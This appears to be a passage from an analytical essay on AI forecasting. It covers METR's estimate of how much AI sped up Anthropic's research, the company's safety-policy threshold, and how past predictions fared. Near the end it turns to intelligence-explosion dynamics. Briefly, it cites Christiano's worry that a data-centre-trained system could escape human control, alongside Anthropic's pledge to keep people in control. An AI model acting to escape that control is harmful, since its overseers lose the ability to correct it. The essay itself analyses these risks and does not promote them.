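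In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the researcher Karthik Tadepalli (2026) applied the same kind of test to a 7-times speed-up, the figure he had earlier used to explain METR's result. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers were 7 times faster would rather fire 98% of them, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

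OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10% to 12%. This comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than 1.3 times, but not by much.

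People may also generalise from their best days. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up, but the rest of his work did not go five times faster. The polls' answer format may have mattered too. He doubts that people who call themselves 12 times as productive would also say they were 1,100% more productive.

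Output is easier to count than feelings, but almost as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implied AI had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

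An experiment avoids both problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between two models, and the gain over working without AI would presumably be larger. But the pilot tested a single task with a clear score, and the newer model might help much less with choosing which experiment to run.

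### Experiment compute

The second step of Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas, stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is used to produce the final models, but Tadepalli objects that it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

He thinks such growth is extremely likely. If AI lets researchers write up and launch more experiments, a sensible company gives them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend multiplies the overall pace by 1.24, even if AI gives researchers no further help.

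Changing that one assumption greatly reduces the labour that Cotra's formula requires.

| Experiment compute | Labour needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Labour needed for three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On its old trend | 4 times | 9 times |
| At twice its old trend | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| Rising above trend in step with labour | 2 times | 3 times |

In the last row, researchers would need a speed-up of 2 or 3 times, which is much closer to the measured figures than to the Slack poll results. The required speed-up would rise again if ideas became harder to find, as in Cotra's third step.

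In a follow-up six days later, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once research compute grows in proportion to AI's help. METR's guess was 80%. The two estimates are closer than they seem. If a company buys more chips because AI has made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the acceleration from those chips too.

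For a forecast, though, it matters which of the two caused the acceleration. AI can keep speeding up researchers as long as it keeps improving, but a company can move only so many chips from other uses to experiments before its total supply sets the limit. If extra experiments explain half of the recent acceleration, that half will be harder to repeat. METR may have taken this into account, since Anthropic showed it detailed figures on computing power and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, neither of which Tadepalli could see.

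### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic provides a test of the threshold argument, because it had written down in advance what level of acceleration would concern it. The threshold appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety policy, under the name "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had clarified the definition in April after readers found it unclear. As Cotra summarises the version in force since 8 July, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

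- It observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In May, before that version took effect, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the report's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR also thought the company's employee survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

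In August, Anthropic's next risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests. METR also read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just under 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

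METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in November, while it was preparing to sell shares. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, says the company had not yet found that any current model met the threshold and was still assessing the data. Four days later, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already passed it.

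On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerned a single model, while the second rested on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, which its policy allows it to count.

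If the July models had crossed the threshold, 118 days passed before Anthropic said so. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months. People inside the company had considered the possibility by August, but outsiders learned of it much later and still have only part of the evidence.

Some of the delay was unavoidable, because a change of pace takes time to show. Suppose a capability index normally rises 15 points a year, and single models often land 4 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the index will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after two months, well within the usual scatter. After six months it will be 7.5 points above, which is hard to miss. A company that waits for a clear measurement of acceleration will therefore always recognise it months late. It can announce acceleration sooner by counting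 the progress it expects, but people disagree about expectations even more than about measurements.

One can also still argue that Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. METR's main estimate from the index is 1.9, slightly below 2, and the baseline for that estimate runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the slow stretch. The policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, so the acceleration could be smaller by that standard.

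The threshold is well short of a SAR, even if Anthropic has crossed it. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control.

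### How forecasters responded

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They now forecast a SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They named METR's assessment as the biggest reason. They took it to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which roughly matches 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's index (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive run of their AI Futures Model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The speed-up also put the real world five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*.

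The group then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, extended | late 2027 |
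| Employees' own estimates of their speed-up, extended | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, and some rely on the kind of self-report that Tadepalli distrusts. A mistake in those data would move several of the dates together. The straight-line methods may also give dates that are too late, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

The February date comes from filtering, which discards every run of the old model that does not match METR's finding. Since fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, the filter keeps only unusual ones. Many of them assume AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because the remaining runs accelerated less sharply. Filtering works well if the old model was basically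 right but had the wrong settings. If the model lacked something important, the surviving runs may match the November speed-up by accident and be wrong about what follows. The group looked for reasons its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but became less comfortable with them after thinking about the causes and seeing new evidence. He also argues that the assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so it should not change the mind of anyone who doubts that a SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI.

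A surprising measurement can mean that the world has changed or that the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and that an assessment like METR's would appear 70% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The forecaster should then raise the chance to about 23%, because 0.04 × 0.7 is 0.028, 0.96 × 0.1 is 0.096, and 0.028 is about 23% of their sum. Filtering the model's runs to keep only those with such a speed-up treats the chance as 100%.

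But someone who started at 20% would end at about 64%, and there were good reasons to start higher than 4%. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and another of about 1.7 times with a Haiku model. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found the result surprising, and thought that those who needed METR's assessment to change their minds should have done so sooner.

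Tadepalli's other new evidence concerns Google DeepMind. Tadepalli and many others had stopped counting it among the leading developers, partly because they believed OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to speed up their research. This autumn, DeepMind's Gemini 4 models largely closed the gap between its publicly released models and theirs, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. But if AI's help with research had become decisive, a company with less of that help should have found it much harder to catch up.

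## How earlier forecasts have fared

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They still could not in 1985, and Simon has been a standard example of the overconfident AI researcher ever since. Over the past two years, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

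### Twenty years away

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257, the oldest from the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the middle of any range and the median answer from any poll of experts.

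The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 forecasters expected AI 16 to 25 years after they wrote. A prediction in that range makes the forecaster's work sound relevant, and nobody can prove it wrong until late in the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

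By 2012, fifteen of the predictions had failed. These had generally put AI about as many years away as the rest did. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity between old and new predictions as weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events.

The study's most striking claim, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one option. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared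 with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The groups were small, but their predictions do seem to differ.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction to the earlier paper but stood by its broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. Experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions were wrong, and people rarely become skilled at this kind of task. Nobody who predicts AGI has ever had the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get the next day.

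The old record is also weaker evidence against forecasters than it looks. Until AGI exists, a prediction of its date can only be wrong or undecided, so all fifteen predictions whose dates had passed were bound to be failures. A 1970 prediction of 2030 may still turn out to be right. People who publish dates may also be unusually optimistic. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count that whole poll as one prediction.

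### The milestones of the 2016 survey

Forecasts about particular tasks can be checked much sooner than forecasts of AGI. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander checked their predictions in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. They were badly wrong about only one milestone. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

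The 2022 survey asked the same questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander checked, all earlier than forecast. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

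Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of a task, whatever the year. Between the two surveys, researchers' dates would have moved six years later if they had done only that, and not at all if they had stuck to their earlier views. The median date moved three years. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have done well partly by luck, because "about seven years" until AI could write an essay happened to be right in 2016 and wrong in 2022.

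Alexander could not yet check the forecasts for distant dates. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. In 2022 they predicted 2037, but AI was doing it by 2026.

### Mathematics and hard programming problems

Forecasters have made their largest recorded errors when predicting AI performance in mathematics, and their predictions about difficult programming have been only slightly better. In the table below, LEAP stands for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

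| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Specialists | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| August 2025 | Benjamin Todd, for LEAP | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
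| 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% within weeks |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a 169-person tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions settled so far. Four of them concerned AI performance on the Olympiad, two exams called MATH and MMLU, and a reading test called QuALITY. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and specialists 24.6%.

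If the four results had been independent, their combined probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong four times for the same reason, so the tournament is much weaker evidence against superforecasters than four independent mistakes would be.

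The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they evidently did not underestimate all technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule of extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

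The forecast of 2054 comes from a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, who expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize. AI took 21 months to solve the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such rapid progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, having expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave the 60% chance by 2040 shown in the table, and about 10% by 2027.

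In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody can predict when a solution will come, because it needs an insight. They guessed from how long it had gone unsolved that it was probably not about to be solved. They thought the arrival of AGI might be even harder to predict, since mathematicians could at least state the Riemann hypothesis, while nobody knows what insights AGI needs.

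The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast went out of date fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. A reader of the institute's article noted that the test had only 15 problems. The leading models had solved one each, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the best score fivefold, but only two of those were problems that no AI had solved before.

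### A survey that was mostly right

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
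| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was close on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two, hacking and computer use. One of the three close forecasts, for fixing software, was seven points too high, which could count as a small miss. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of 24%, while the survey was open. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 passed their one-year forecast within weeks.

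The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an old figure for OpenAI's revenue, from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the right figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

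### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario that runs through to superintelligence. Many readers took its title as a prediction of the date. The group has since added a note that 2027 was its most likely single year and that its median estimates were later than 2027.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. By October, Todd put it at 70% to 90% and considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. At 75% of the predicted pace, changes that the scenario fits into twelve months take sixteen months.

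The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped them into categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they thought this was a worse guide. Progress was also uneven. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By November, AI was also speeding up AI research more than the scenario had predicted, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right.

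The group became less confident in its scenario, then more confident. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved out to late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it back to mid-2028 after new results from METR, and by August it was November 2027. None of these dates has arrived, so the scenario's good score for its first year and a half does not yet show that its most dramatic part is right.

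### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have made several short-term predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, had settled five by September. It marked four as missed:

- Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted in January 2025 that AI agents would join the workforce that year.
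- Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon be writing 90% of code, which the site scored at the end of the year.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then working part-time at Google, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them.

Altman's prediction was early by perhaps a few months. In late 2025 agents still failed at nearly all real freelance jobs, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Musk's prediction still looks wrong a year after its deadline, since no model in Epoch's November test met the standard of an ordinary employee on any task.

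The verdict on Hinton's forecast depends on what the scorer measures. The site counted radiologists, whose number in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice to stop training them, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, because a hospital might employ just as many radiologists either way.

The site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right. The one success was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano about the Olympiad gold medal. Someone who scored only the forecasts in the mathematics table would conclude that nobody is ever too optimistic about AI. Some predictions can't be scored at all. Amodei said in early 2025 that AGI could come as early as 2026, and its failure to arrive then would not prove him wrong,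 because he said only that it could.

### What a good record is worth

In October 2026 Todd compared how all these groups' forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers and other experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

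The comparison includes Todd's own forecasts. For three of them, the outcome fell within the range Todd had given, and two were much too slow. The conclusion that nearly everyone was too cautious counts against Todd's numbers, but it also suits Todd's March 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility.

Todd gives two reasons for those errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd guessed halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The uncertainty about whether fast progress would last also affects the ranking of the groups, which covers one fast period and so mostly favors people who expected one. If progress had slowed in 2025, superforecasters would have ranked first and company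 leaders would have done badly.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. More recently, forecasters have underestimated revenue, but most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

The size of these errors is a poor guide to correcting a forecast of AGI, because nothing in the record shows which error such a forecast is likely to share. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to need a little over five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, and it came within three points of that in 13 months, about five times as fast. The median LEAP expert in spring 2026 expected AGI in 2050, 24 years away. Dividing that wait by five gives 2031, but a correction based on forecasts of GDP would leave the date at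 2050.

Comparing people with different AGI timelines does not help much either. In the 2025 survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group's slight lead could easily be chance. One reason is that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about how close AGI is. The survey also cannot show how accurate someone who expects AGI in 2100 would have been, since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

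The Forecasting Research Institute hoped its tournament would show whose long-range views to trust, but it found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has not, both groups will score almost perfectly, so the result will hardly help anyone choose between them.

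## Why informed people differ by decades

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, have seen much the same evidence. In a podcast conversation of 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and improves so fast that it soon surpasses every human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance of this before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil at about 20%. They agreed that the difference was not huge. Yet Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

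Two people who disagree about one probability can have median forecasts more than a decade apart. Suppose an intelligence explosion before 2029 would bring AGI by then, and that without one, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the following thirty years. Someone who gives the explosion a 55% chance has a median before 2029. Someone who gives it 20% needs 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points to reach 50%. Those take three eighths of the thirty years, or about 11 years, so the median falls in early 2040.

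Other forecasters changed their minds that month. Paul Christiano, who had argued against large steps in 2021 and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that superintelligence might be a year away. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted both conversations, would have said earlier in the year that it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

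| Who | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything, if developers do not slow down | about a 1 in 3 chance within a year |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | about 20% before 2029 |
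| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | median of 2040 |

### When feedback speeds up research

Christiano's main short-term worry, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that automation will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of AI research labour. Better researchers build better AI, which then does better research. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September that this loop could set off an intelligence explosion.

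Feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion, because the easiest improvements run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the condition, using an equation from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, and lower if they get in each other's way. β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find.

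Once AI does all the research, *L* equals the company's computing power multiplied by *A*. If computing power stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Economists often express this as the ratio λ/β. If a company kept doubling its research workforce at regular intervals, efficiency would eventually double λ/β times for every doubling of the workforce. With AI researchers, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. The process therefore accelerates if and only if doubling the workforce more than doubles efficiency.

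In the next table, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If experiment compute stays fixed, that value of λ follows from Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally. The values of β are invented.

| β | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.3 months | 2.6 years |
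| 0.4 | 1.25 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 11 months | 7 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11 years | 37 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A forecaster who accepts the top row expects this before 2030, while one who accepts the bottom row expects it in the 2060s, even though both agree that AI will do all the research and that progress starts at the same speed.

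If a company could expand its experiment compute as fast as its AI workforce grew, λ would be 1 instead of 0.5. With β at 0.6, the ten doublings would then take just under two years instead of seven, and each would be faster than the last instead of slower. Erdil's doubts are about the case with fixed resources. He does not think there is enough evidence that AI could use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much more efficiently that progress would keep accelerating through many powers of ten.

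Nobody has measured the ratio well. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates the strength of the feedback today at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is just enough for it to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a similar analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely without ruling it out, since β can be well above zero and still smaller than λ.

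Two METR researchers who worked with seven economists on a paper about the same economics are less sceptical. In a METR note (2026), they list ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and they call their estimates a loose first draft.

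Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Five weeks later, METR's assessment of Anthropic weakened that argument. It did much less to settle the ratio, because progress can double in speed once, as AI takes over work from people, and then slow again. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Even a very strong feedback effect has a speed limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises the generation time, which is how long it takes to turn one improvement into a system that can find the next. Some models predict that capability will head towards infinity by a fixed date, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If a company always needs at least a few weeks to train and test a new model, the acceleration will probably end once the generation time falls to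 those few weeks.

### Knowledge from outside AI research

The equation describes how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, but not what they know. A thousand times as many might design excellent training methods and still be unable to manage a hospital.

Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to lead quickly to AI that beats top experts at everything, because a company would use the SAR to build it. Tadepalli reports that people who expect later dates usually answer that the company would also need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. He finds it generally plausible that open-ended tasks will hold AI back, but says he has not thought about it enough to take a side.

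*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that AI researchers can make most of the improvements in data themselves. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Someone who knows machine learning can do both without knowing medicine or law.

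This is good evidence about pre-training, but companies now also train models on specific jobs. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Designers of the Excel environments have to know what a good financial model looks like, and they can't always learn that by filtering web pages more cleverly.

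Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks today's models need so much data because their learning methods are poor, and that automated researchers would soon fix this. A trainee surgeon becomes competent after hundreds of operations, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need millions of recordings. But some knowledge is slow to acquire however good the learner is. If a trial follows patients for five years, an AI would have to wait that long for the results, unless it could predict them accurately enough to skip the trial.

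Christiano doubts that AI would need such experience to become dangerous. He argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. One could therefore accept Erdil's date for when every job will be automated and still share Christiano's fear about the next twelve months.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

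Patel changed his mind largely because of models' progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and by autumn 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to follow the same course, because researchers in both fields can quickly check whether an idea works.

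Toby Ord points out that AI is automating proof, with very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, and he thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, and would gladly pay for thousands of small improvements that nobody understands.

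His main example is the transformer. Many researchers had already worked on attention, its central ingredient, before a team at Google published the design in 2017. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining what was already known. If most breakthroughs are like this, a persistent AI with wide knowledge of the literature should be able to find many of them.

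The transformer looks easy in hindsight, though, and one success does not show how many similar combinations failed. In a reply to Patel, Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define the right measure before anyone can make progress on it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat on.

Patel lists several existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. In principle, one could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and test whether it discovers general relativity. But METR found no use for the AI tests that models designed, which suggests that people still have to do the part of the job that Wu describes.

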